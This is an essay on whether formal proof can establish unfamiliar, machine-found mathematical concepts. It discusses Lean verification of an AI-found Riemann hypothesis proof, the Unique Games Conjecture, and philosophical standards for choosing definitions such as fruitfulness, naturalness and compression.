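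The sceptic's claim about what can be stated is therefore wrong, since the weights already define the function. The claim about what can be found holds in a weaker form. For all but small networks, a person or machine has to find either a certificate that fits a known rule or a description of the network that is much shorter than a list of cases. Neither has to resemble an existing human concept. The claim about understanding holds fully, because engineers can prove that a robot arm is stable using a function that means nothing to them.

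## Unfamiliar definitions inside proofs of familiar statements

Engineers can leave a learned stability function unexplained because it appears only in the proof, not in the theorem. The same is true of many other definitions. To know what a theorem claims, a reader must understand the definitions its statement depends on. The proof can use other definitions, however unfamiliar, and a checker will still certify the result. In principle, a proof could therefore settle a century-old question using a concept that nobody has named.

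### A definition that no reader needs

Suppose a token starts at column 0, row 0 of an endless grid. Each move takes it one column to the right and either one row up or one row down. Can it ever reach column 100, row 35? Here is the outline of a Lean proof that it cannot, with dots in place of the individual steps:

```
import Mathlib

inductive Reach : ℤ → ℤ → Prop
  | start : Reach 0 0
  | up   (x y : ℤ) : Reach x y → Reach (x + 1) (y + 1)
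  | down (x y : ℤ) : Reach x y → Reach (x + 1) (y - 1)

def glim (x y : ℤ) : ℤ := 7 * x + 13 * y

theorem glim_even (x y : ℤ) (h : Reach x y) : Even (glim x y) := by ...

theorem never : ¬ Reach 100 35 := by ...
```

`Reach` describes the squares the token can get to, and the last line is the claim that (100, 35) is not one of them. A reader needs to understand only these two parts. "Glim" is an invented quantity, seven times the column plus thirteen times the row. It starts at 0, and a move up adds 20 while a move down subtracts 6, so it is always even. At (100, 35) it would be 700 + 455 = 1,155, which is odd, so the token never gets there. A reader who has no idea why anyone would think of glim can still trust the theorem.

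DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, describe the two parts of a theorem in Lean. The part before the word "by" is the type signature, which declares what the theorem will establish. The part after "by" constructs the proof, often with automated tools whose output people cannot follow. Readers judge from the signature whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

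One can find out which definitions matter by copying the final statement into a new file and adding only what it needs to compile. The file needs `Reach` but not `glim`. The check also requires listing the axioms the proof uses, in case someone has hidden a new one among the definitions.

### How many definitions a statement depends on

Stating the Riemann hypothesis requires few definitions. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is a complex number with real part above 1. The function extends in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that wherever ζ(s) = 0, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is ½. The real parts of these zeros control how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

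Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines of Lean a person must read to trust the 2026 proof of the hypothesis and of its generalisation to related functions. Even these lines can mislead a reader, because zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to make ζ(1) about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude s = 1. If the value there had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the statement would have been false. Mathlib now excludes s = 1 and also contains a proof that the value there is not 0.

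Other famous statements take far more reading. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. This inference is reasonable for a complete list, since a badly defined group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false.

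A wrong definition can also make a theorem too easy to prove. DeDeo and Duede give the example of an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes. The attempt defined "prime" so strictly that no number qualified. Any claim about all primes was then true, because there were no primes to contradict it. Mathematicians guard against this by testing definitions on many examples. DeDeo and Duede point out that these tests give only inductive evidence that a formal statement means what people intend, however certain the proof is.

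### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof itself was a Lean archive of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he did not publish a written version, which he estimated would have run past 250,000 pages. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, shows that two files contain all of the archive's claims and the other 175,185 serve only to prove them.

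The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They put the statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib in a file that imports only Mathlib, then used two independent programs to confirm that the archive proves exactly that statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that all 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions the statement uses. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

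None of these checks required anyone to know what the other files were about. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can still use the theorem. Pagel notes that they have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without the "if", and they depend only on the statement of the hypothesis.

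*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate bounds certain weighted sums over primes by a function that grows only slightly faster than √x, for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. If ζ had a zero with real part above ½, the sums would exceed such a bound somewhere, so there is no such zero. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none have real part below ½ either.

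The ceiling comes from chains of about √x theta lifts, or about a thousand when x is a million. A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and number theorists were using it long before 2026.

So far, the concepts inside the proof seem more familiar than its length suggests. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador compared five proofs written in Lean and found that this one had steps in the most fields (12) and the largest share of links between different fields (29%). Those figures are rough, because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by name. The map of the archive used a different automatic method, which agreed with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time. But the number theorist Filippo Nuccio had the same impression.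 In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports his remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

This makes the Riemann proof a good example of a certified proof that nobody understands, but a weaker example of one built on new concepts. It may contain such concepts. Pagel expects the archive to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but says that "no one knows where or what".

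### What people have extracted from it

Three attempts to shorten or explain the proof appeared within two weeks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a guide Rubinstein wrote with the help of several AI systems. The guide deduces the hypothesis from a single inequality, then reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses in classical terms. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, rewrote the Lean proof in a compact edition and a more readable one. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that needs only the average of the prime sum's values at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on).

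| Version | Date | Length | Is the proof complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's archive | 20 November | About 17 million lines of Lean | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | No, none of the 13 hypotheses is proved outright |
| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines of Lean | Yes |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines of Lean | Yes |
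| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | A short derivation | No, the key arithmetic bound is missing |

Only the Lean versions are complete. Both versions for human readers explain how the hypothesis follows from a bound on primes, but neither proves the bound, which is the difficult part.

Holtz comes closest to reusing something from inside the proof. For a construction that uses repeated theta lifts, the paper restates the missing bound in a form that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. Mathematicians often do this to separate an idea from the calculation in which they found it. But the restated bound is still used for the same theorem. None of these accounts mentions a definition from the archive that somebody has named and then used to prove something else. Two weeks is not long, and Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

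### The October release and the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 includes more candidates. According to Xena, about 45% of them came with some Lean code, though not always for the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code shows only that the paper's new ideas are enough to prove that corollary. In mid-November, Xena added that for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all the tests needed to interpret the code.

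The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables in which each variable's value determines the other's. For example, the variables might be remainders after division by 5, with the constraints x − y = 1, y − z = 2 and x − z = 4. The first two constraints imply x − z = 3, so at most two of the three can hold. It is easy to decide whether all the constraints in a game can hold together, by trying each value for one variable and working out the rest.

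In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few constraints may fail. If each variable has enough possible values, he proposed, it is NP-hard to tell games in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from games in which at most 1% can, and the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture would also limit how well an algorithm can divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The standard algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

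Proving the conjecture requires a procedure that converts a problem already known to be hard into unique games, so that solvable cases become games of the 99% kind and unsolvable cases become games of the 1% kind. The theorem implies that such a procedure exists but does not restrict its form, so a reader can fully understand the result without seeing the procedure. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof uses a completely new construction. If she is right, this proof is better evidence than the Riemann proof that an unfamiliar concept can gain support from a familiar question. Aaronson also thinks mathematicians could put the ideas in the October papers to many other uses, but that is still a prediction.

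### What it takes to credit a particular idea

A checker certifies a complete derivation. To say that one idea in it settles the question, a person has to describe the idea and show that the derivation works that way. DeDeo and Duede frame this as the question of when a formal derivation corresponds to an informal proof. On what they call the thin reading, the two correspond if some formal derivation of the same theorem exists. They object that this would validate theorems rather than proofs.

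Their example is a flawed proof that there is no largest prime. It starts from the assumption that N is the largest prime, and its mistake is the step from there to the conclusion that the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1, must be prime. If N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct argument uses the fact that the result has a prime factor larger than N, here 11. Lean can prove that there is no largest prime, but this does not repair the flawed argument.

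DeDeo and Duede therefore require that the formal statement adequately represent the intended theorem and that the formal steps track the informal ones, preserving how each step depends on the others. They describe three kinds of evidence for this, any of which further evidence could overturn: the two proofs have a similar structure, people wrote one by following the other, or one helps to explain the other.

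In their main examples, a human proof came first. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a theorem about sets of numbers, has 17 labelled results, and people turned it into at least 910 definitions and lemmas in Lean. Each of these has its own readable signature, which makes it easier to judge whether the Lean proof matches the written one. The Riemann theorems depend on 1,484,729 such items, including those from existing libraries, and no human proof came first. People are now writing the informal proof by following the formal one. The match is best where *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* links a component to the Lean source and reports that a checker verified it in isolation, as it does for the steps from the prime bound to the theorem. Nobody has yet written an informal proof of the bound itself to compare with the derivation.

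De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition the archive is not yet a proof. It does meet David Hilbert's older definition, which Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and which requires only a list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. The choice of definition doesn't change the evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede's objection matters more for the concepts inside the archive, since a concept that nobody can follow is of little use for anything else.

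### Enough for the proof, but perhaps not needed

A proof can show that a concept is enough to settle a question without showing that the concept is necessary, or even good. In the proof about the token, 7 and 13 could be replaced by any two odd numbers. The simplest choice, column plus row, makes it obvious that all that matters is whether the total is odd or even. A longer proof may contain thousands of definitions like glim that are useful in that proof and nowhere else.

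Sernau's rewriting suggests that much of the Riemann archive was disposable in this way. The compact edition proves the same five theorems in less than 0.5% of the lines. Some of that reduction may come from removing repetition rather than concepts, and line counts cannot separate the two. A concept that survives several rewritings by different people is more likely to be important, though a different proof might still avoid it. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao as saying that the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

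There is already some evidence that the Riemann argument is general. Alpöge's archive also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, an infinite family of functions related to the zeta function. But number theorists had long treated the two hypotheses as versions of one problem. The evidence would be stronger if the argument were used in a proof about something quite different, which is the test Lakatos proposed for new concepts.

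This way of supporting a concept also depends on which questions people have already asked. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and the Unique Games Conjecture from 2002, and both use vocabulary that predates any machine's work on them. A machine-found concept can gain support from a proof before anyone understands the concept, but only if it helps with an existing question, however real the regularity behind it. The formula that predicts a knot's volume from its Jones polynomial, for example, has not settled any older problem.

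A proof also supports only what appears in it. Some patterns in Claude's weights led it to try long chains of theta lifts, but the theorem does not show that those patterns are reliable, and the same is true of the knot-signature network. A proof directly supports what a network has learned only when the network's own function is part of the proof, as it is with a learned certificate.

Readers can skip a definition only as long as nobody wants to state a theorem about it. Once a mathematician writes "every chain of theta lifts of this kind has the following property", the definition of such a chain becomes part of the statement, and readers have to understand it. Someone also has to choose which of its many equivalent or nearly equivalent versions to use.

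## Whether choosing a definition brings familiarity back

The sceptic can also argue that familiarity may still matter when mathematicians choose definitions. Mathematicians can define endlessly many quantities, and a proof checker will accept correct theorems about any of them, so something other than proof determines which definitions they keep. If they keep the ones that resemble concepts they already know, familiarity determines which machine-found patterns get a name, and mathematicians prove theorems about those patterns only afterwards.

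In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh recounts how the American mathematician Edward Huntington raised this issue in the early twentieth century. Huntington had built up the algebra of logic from two operations, ab ("a and b") and a′ ("not a"). One of the theorems used another symbol, ∨, defined by a ∨ b = (a′b′)′, so "a or b" means that a and b are not both false. Huntington asked why anyone had singled out this combination. He said that "mathematics as such gives no answer" and attributed the choice to human volition.

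Two statements can be true or false in four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible logical operations on them, few enough to name them all. For three statements there are 256 operations, and for six there are about 18 quintillion, too many to name. Similarly, Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, points out that a program could derive a million theorems from a set of axioms and produce only a few that interest mathematicians. Pantsar wrote that only people could pick these out. AI agents now choose problems and conjectures too, but they also need some standard for choosing.

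Huntington's answer is a little too strong, because there is a mathematical reason to single out ∨. The statement a ∨ b is the strongest one that follows from a alone and also from b alone, since it implies all the others. But this is a reason only for someone who already cares which statements imply which.

### A theorem made true by its definition

It is easy to define a term that makes a theorem true and worthless. Take the formula that Craven and colleagues found for estimating a knot's volume from its Jones polynomial, and call a hyperbolic knot "docile" if the formula's error for that knot is at most 3%. Then the following is a theorem:

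For every docile knot, the formula gives the volume to within 3%.

The proof takes one line, and the figure-eight knot is no longer a counterexample because it is not docile. But the only known way to tell whether a knot is docile is to compute its volume, and by then the formula is unnecessary. Lakatos's "simple" polyhedra are different because one can tell that a surface will stretch flat without counting its vertices, edges and faces, so the theorem about V − E + F provides new information.

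The word "docile" could still be useful in another theorem. Someone might prove, for example, that nearly all large random knots are docile, or that hardly any are. Proving either result would take real work and would reveal something about the pattern the network found. So one cannot tell from a definition alone whether it is worthless.

### Goodman's riddle and a contrived signature

Contrived definitions also complicate the use of evidence, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the mid-twentieth century with his "new riddle of induction". An object is "grue" if it is first observed before 2030 and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first generalisation implies that emeralds first observed in 2030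 or later will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

The date in its definition is a poor reason to reject "grue", because which words need a date depends on the language one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

Goodman answered that people should project the better entrenched predicate, meaning the one they have used more often in past predictions. A new predicate can inherit some entrenchment from related older ones. His answer is close to what the sceptic suspects, since it makes a history of human use the deciding factor. Critics object that it doesn't explain why "green" became entrenched, and so makes its advantage look like an accident of language.

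The same problem arises for learned patterns. The "skewed signature" of a knot could be defined as its signature if the knot can be drawn with at most 80 crossings, and as its signature plus 2 otherwise. No knot in Davies and colleagues' data needs more than 80 crossings, so the network's 78% accuracy is equally good evidence that geometry predicts the signature and that it predicts the skewed signature.

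The first of the group's theorems doesn't settle the matter, because it holds for both the signature and the skewed signature. It bounds the gap between twice the signature and the slope by c vol(K)/inj(K)³. Replacing the signature with the skewed signature changes the gap by at most 4. Since a ball of radius inj(K) fits inside the knot's complement, vol(K) is at least (4/3)π inj(K)³, so vol(K)/inj(K)³ is more than 4. The theorem therefore holds for the skewed signature if c is increased by 1.

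Other theorems do distinguish them, including Murasugi's lower bound on the number of holes in a surface in four-dimensional space with the knot as its edge. Some knots that need more than 80 crossings are the edge of a disc, which has no holes, so their signature is 0. Their skewed signature is 2, so the bound would wrongly require a hole if it used the skewed signature. Subtracting 2 for every knot that needs more than 80 crossings would fix this, but many other theorems would need the same correction. Someone who started with the skewed signature would soon find it worthwhile to define the ordinary one, but someone who started with the ordinary one would gain nothing from the skewed one. This reason to prefer the ordinary signature doesn't depend on which signature people are used to, although it does assume that the other theorems are worth having.

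Contrived terms also weaken the evidence for an unproved conjecture. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) appeals to a "no-miracle" principle that any surprising mathematical truth must have a reason. He restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements and proposes criteria for naturalness. The restriction is needed because someone who can invent definitions after seeing a table of data can always make a coincidence look like a law.

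### Carnap's standards for replacing a vague concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by an exact one "explication". As Brun (2016) notes, Carnap's classic account is in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, and he did not think that an explication always had to use formal methods. The new concept should meet four standards:

- It is exact.
- It is similar enough to the old concept to replace it for the purposes people have in mind.
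- It is fruitful, meaning that it allows people to state many general laws.
- It is as simple as the other three standards allow.

One of Carnap's examples is the word "fish", which once included whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, since they could make many more general statements about the remaining animals. Carnap accepted considerable differences between the old concept and the new one, so similarity was not his most important standard.

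The similarity standard doesn't bring familiarity back when a definition replaces a learned pattern, because the new concept has to be similar to a network's function, which nobody grasps, rather than to a vague human idea. A definition is similar to that function if it gives the same answers. Natural slope meets this standard because it predicts the signature as often as the network did, and it would do so even if topologists had never seen anything like it.

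Similarity to the network cannot be the only standard, because a list of the network's weights would then be the best definition. Such a list is exact and matches the network everywhere, and it falls short only on fruitfulness and simplicity. Mathematicians may also give up some similarity to get a proof, as they did when they reordered elliptic curves by height. So if familiarity determines which definitions mathematicians choose, it probably does so through their judgements of what is fruitful or simple.

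### Four claims about familiarity

The complaint that mathematicians choose familiar definitions can mean any of the following:

- They build definitions from familiar parts.
- They choose definitions that resemble familiar concepts.
- They choose definitions that help with familiar questions.
- People with familiar tastes decide which definitions are good.

All four claims could be true without making any proof invalid. Proof would still be a neutral way to establish a given statement. The claims matter if proving theorems is also supposed to be a neutral way to find out which machine-found patterns deserve a concept.

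Familiar parts do little harm, since addition, multiplication and comparison are enough to define even a network with a million weights.

Choosing definitions for their resemblance to existing concepts would do the most damage. If mathematicians named only what looked familiar, a real regularity could go without a theorem just because it was strange. Venkatesh gives evidence that resemblance does influence them. Gauss chose the sign ≡ for numbers that leave the same remainder because of the analogy with the equals sign. Number theorists also like to work with remainders modulo a prime, where division works much as it does in school arithmetic. Division doesn't work that way modulo 6, since 2 × 3 leaves remainder 0 even though neither 2 nor 3 does.

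This preference may be particular to humans. One problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. Venkatesh solved it by considering one prime at a time. DeepMind's program AlphaProof worked modulo ab + 1, which in effect handles all the prime factors of ab + 1 at once. Both approaches are correct, and a trained number theorist can easily translate between them. Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out partly because it suits human psychology.

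The concepts people choose can also affect what they discover. The QR algorithm, a standard way to find the eigenvalues of a matrix, splits the matrix into a product of two special matrices, Q and R, multiplies them in the opposite order to get RQ, and repeats. Pure mathematicians know the splitting as a theorem about choosing perpendicular directions in a space, and in those terms swapping the factors makes little sense. Pure mathematicians did not discover the algorithm, and Venkatesh finds that very few of them know it.

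Huntington kept the benefits of resemblance without letting it affect the logic. In axioms for the same algebra, Huntington drew circles around the usual signs for addition, multiplication and "less than". The circles made the signs "sufficiently unfamiliar to remind us of their true character" as undefined symbols, with only the properties that the axioms give them. The reminder is useful because ⊕ stands for "or", so a ⊕ a = a, unlike in ordinary addition. The plus sign inside the circle still suggests useful guesses, such as a ⊕ b = b ⊕ a, but the reader must prove them from the axioms. A proof checker doesn't rely on familiar names either. If someone replaced "natural slope" with a nonsense word throughout a Lean file, every proof would still work.

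Ruelle (2013), in *Post-Human Mathematics*, imagines a computer that proves an important theorem whose statement no human can grasp, because it has no reasonably short translation into human mathematical language. People might still accept that the theorem is important if it implied several conjectures that they did understand. A strange concept could gain support this way without resembling a familiar one, but only because it helped with questions people already had.

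When people check a proof, their preference for familiar styles can interfere. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a problem of Gauss's about which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation. Mathematicians disregarded his solution until after his death, when others had found different proofs and Heegner's turned out to be essentially valid. To explain this, Venkatesh mentions imprecisions in the older work that Heegner relied on, his status as an outsider and, more tentatively, a style of explicit formulas that had gone out of fashion. A formal proof would have removed the doubt about correctness, though mathematicians could still have found the method unattractive.

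### Fruitfulness and naturalness

If resemblance is not the right standard, we need another standard to rule out concepts like "grue" and the skewed signature. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, Tappenden argues that mathematicians judge definitions largely by their fruitfulness, and that this is more than a matter of convenience. Every theorem has infinitely many consequences, most of them trivial, so a fruitful definition must lead to significant ones. For Tappenden, a consequence can be significant because it helps explain why something is true.

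The main example is the Legendre symbol. A number n is a square modulo a prime p if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p. The nonzero squares modulo 7 leave remainders 1, 2 and 4. The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 0 if p divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not.

The symbol gives a short statement of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about two different odd primes p and q. In ordinary words, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one of them is a square modulo the other. With the symbol, the theorem becomes

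(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4)

For 3 and 7, the exponent is 3, so the right-hand side is −1. Indeed, 3 is not a square modulo 7, while 7 is a square modulo 3 because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. Gauss's first proof had eight separate cases, which Dirichlet reduced to two by using a slightly more general symbol.

This looks like a trick at first, since the theorem is one line long only because someone put the cases into the definition, and a definition by cases looks a lot like "grue". Tappenden compares it to inventing the concept "is a milkshake or Saturn" to claim a unified theory of milkshakes and Saturn.

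Later mathematics supports the choice of symbol, however. The symbol satisfies (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p), so the product of two non-squares is a square modulo p. Modulo 7, for example, neither 3 nor 5 is a square, but their product, 15, leaves remainder 1, which is. Number theorists spent nearly two centuries looking for the general law behind quadratic reciprocity and similar theorems for cubes and higher powers. They arrived at Artin reciprocity, which uses a function called the Artin symbol. For squares, the Artin symbol is exactly the Legendre symbol.

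Tappenden acknowledges that anyone can rig up a generalisation of any function. The evidence that the Legendre symbol is natural is that the general theory connects areas that seemed to have little in common, including the division of circles, complex analysis and elliptic functions. Tappenden therefore holds that whether the symbol is natural is a mathematical question, and that one cannot answer it from the form of the definition.

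Algebraic number theorists have replaced the school definition of a prime with a less familiar one. By the school definition, a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. By the other, a prime is a number that divides at least one factor of any product it divides. The two definitions are equivalent for whole numbers greater than 1, but not for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. Among these numbers, 2 meets the school definition because it has no proper factors. It fails the other because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but divides neither of those factors. Number theorists kept the word "prime" for the less familiar definition because the most important facts about primes depend on it, and they call numbers that meet the school definition "irreducible".

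Complex numbers also met resistance before mathematicians accepted them. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli used them to solve x³ = 15x + 4. The standard formula gives the solution as a cube root of 2 + 11i plus a cube root of 2 − 11i, where i² = −1. Suitable cube roots are 2 + i and 2 − i, which add up to the real solution 4.

Avigad gives an older question that complex numbers clarify. Diophantus noticed that multiplying two sums of two squares seems to give another one. For example, 5 = 2² + 1², 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². School algebra can prove this but leaves it mysterious. With complex numbers, multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i. If a² + b² measures the size of a + bi, then multiplying two numbers also multiplies their sizes, so 4 + 7i has size 5 × 13 = 65. Complex numbers also made it possible to prove the prime number theorem in 1896, using Riemann's zeta function.

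This history does not completely refute the sceptic. Complex numbers obey most of the rules of ordinary arithmetic, so they were never entirely strange. They had already proved useful when they gained wide acceptance in the nineteenth century, but that happened only after mathematicians had learned to picture them as points in a plane. Becoming familiar probably helped them gain acceptance.

Fruitfulness depends on human choices at one point, when people judge that a consequence is significant. The philosopher David Corfield compares mathematical concepts of this sort to the natural kinds of science, and asks whether they depend on varying human interests. But once people have asked a question, they cannot decide by taste whether a definition helps to answer it. Mathematicians also did not choose that the Artin symbol would reproduce the Legendre symbol.

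Tappenden also suggests a connection with Goodman's riddle. Euler conjectured quadratic reciprocity from examples decades before Gauss proved it, so "is a square modulo p" was a good predicate to project from known cases to unknown ones. If a definition comes from a learned pattern, mathematicians can check, before they have a proof, whether regularities stated with it continue to hold for larger or different objects. The definition doesn't need to look familiar for this test, but testing can miss rare exceptions, as it did with the first conjecture about knot signatures.

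### Independent definitions that agree

Another sign that a definition is not arbitrary is that people reach the same concept by different routes. The best-known example is the computable function, whose value a person could find by following step-by-step instructions. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church defined such functions using rules for substituting one expression into another. Alan Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. The definitions look different, but logicians soon proved that they define exactly the same functions.

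The definitions of computability have been proved equivalent, so establishing that they agree takes no human judgement. Their agreement would mean little if they differed only trivially. "Greater than 3 and less than 10" agrees with "one of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9", but that doesn't make either one important. The agreement about computability is impressive because nobody designed the definitions to match and proving them equivalent took work.

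However, the logicians were all trying to capture the same informal idea. Turing began by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. The logicians' agreement shows that this idea had a definite boundary, but it does not show that someone without human interests would have cared about it. Definitions that agree in one setting can also differ in a wider one, as the two definitions of a prime do.

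The claim that these definitions capture the informal idea is called Church's thesis. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, uses computability as an example of a concept that people introduce through rough explanations and a few sample cases, but which nevertheless seems to have an exact boundary. A squeezing argument tries to show where such a boundary lies. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the method to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel, who applied it to valid statements of first-order logic, those that are true whatever their non-logical terms mean. The argument has three steps:

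1. If a standard proof system proves a statement, the statement is valid in the informal sense.
2. If a statement is valid in the informal sense, no interpretation built from sets makes it false.
3. If no such interpretation makes a statement false, the proof system proves it.

The third step is Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that the two exact concepts cover the same statements. The informal concept lies between them, so it must cover those statements too.

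Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, notes that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematical. The first two steps connect an informal concept to formal ones, and a reader has to accept them because no theorem can establish them. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, argues that a squeezing argument amounts to an informal proof of Church's thesis, but calls this a minority view, and other philosophers have rejected the argument.

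A squeezing argument in Kreisel's sense needs people who grasp the informal concept well enough to accept those two steps, and for a learned pattern there may be no such people. The network's function, however, is exact from the start. If mathematicians could prove that it is always at least some quantity A and at most some quantity B, and that A equals B, they would know exactly what it computes without appealing to anyone's intuition. This would show that their definition matches the network, but they would still have to prove that the network is right about knots or primes.

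Agreement between AI systems could also count as evidence, but only if the systems are sufficiently independent. Two models trained on the same human literature may propose the same definition because both learned people's habits.

### Compression, and the language it depends on

Compression comes closest to a standard that a machine could apply without relying on human preferences. Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose that a good collection of theorems is short to write down, yet many other provable statements follow from it in a few steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" gains nothing on this measure, since the result is about as long as the original list. Nor does an ugly variant of a known theorem, unless it is shorter or helps to prove more.

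Definitions fit into this scheme. Suppose an expression of 20 symbols appears twice, taking up 40 symbols. Giving it a one-symbol name takes about 22 symbols for the definition and 2 for its uses, a total of 24. Bengio and Whitammer say that a new symbol is already useful for compression if it appears more than once, which is true for long expressions but not for very short ones. A three-symbol expression that appears twice takes up 6 symbols without a definition and 7 with one.

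Compression is also a reason to reject the skewed signature, because that signature would make many theorems longer. But this result depends on which language and theorems one uses.

Kolmogorov complexity is the usual precise measure of description length. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. Pantsar's example is a row of twenty b's, which has a shorter description than a random string of the same length. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters for very long strings, but the fixed amount can be larger than an entire short definition. So Goodman's problem returns when one compares two short definitions on their own. It is less serious when each definition has to shorten a large body of theorems, because the length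 of the translating program is added only once.

What counts as one step is also a matter of choice. A group is a collection of things with a multiplication and an inverse that obey a few rules, such as x(yz) = (xy)z. Venkatesh describes how William McCune used the program OTTER to prove that a single equation is enough to define one:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

A person can easily check that every group satisfies this equation, because the left-hand side simplifies to u. The proof of the converse took about thirty lines, and even the first few are hard for a person to follow. This is the best possible definition of a group by number of axioms, but Venkatesh could never use it in a course. Bengio and Whitammer's measure could explain why, since it also counts the steps needed to reach other theorems. But logicians traditionally made each step small enough for a person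 to grasp at once, and the designers of programs like OTTER deliberately dropped that limit, so a definition that saves a person many steps might save a machine very few.

The choice of theorems is a bigger problem. Bengio and Whitammer want a training goal that needs no human labels for what is interesting. In principle, they would compress all the statements that follow from the axioms, but people choose the axioms, and the full calculation would take far too much computation. As practical substitutes, Bengio and Whitammer suggest counting how often other proofs use a theorem, or testing whether a learner can predict which statements in an unseen part of Mathlib are provable. They also recommend training first on theorems that people already find interesting. All of these rely on mathematics that people selected.

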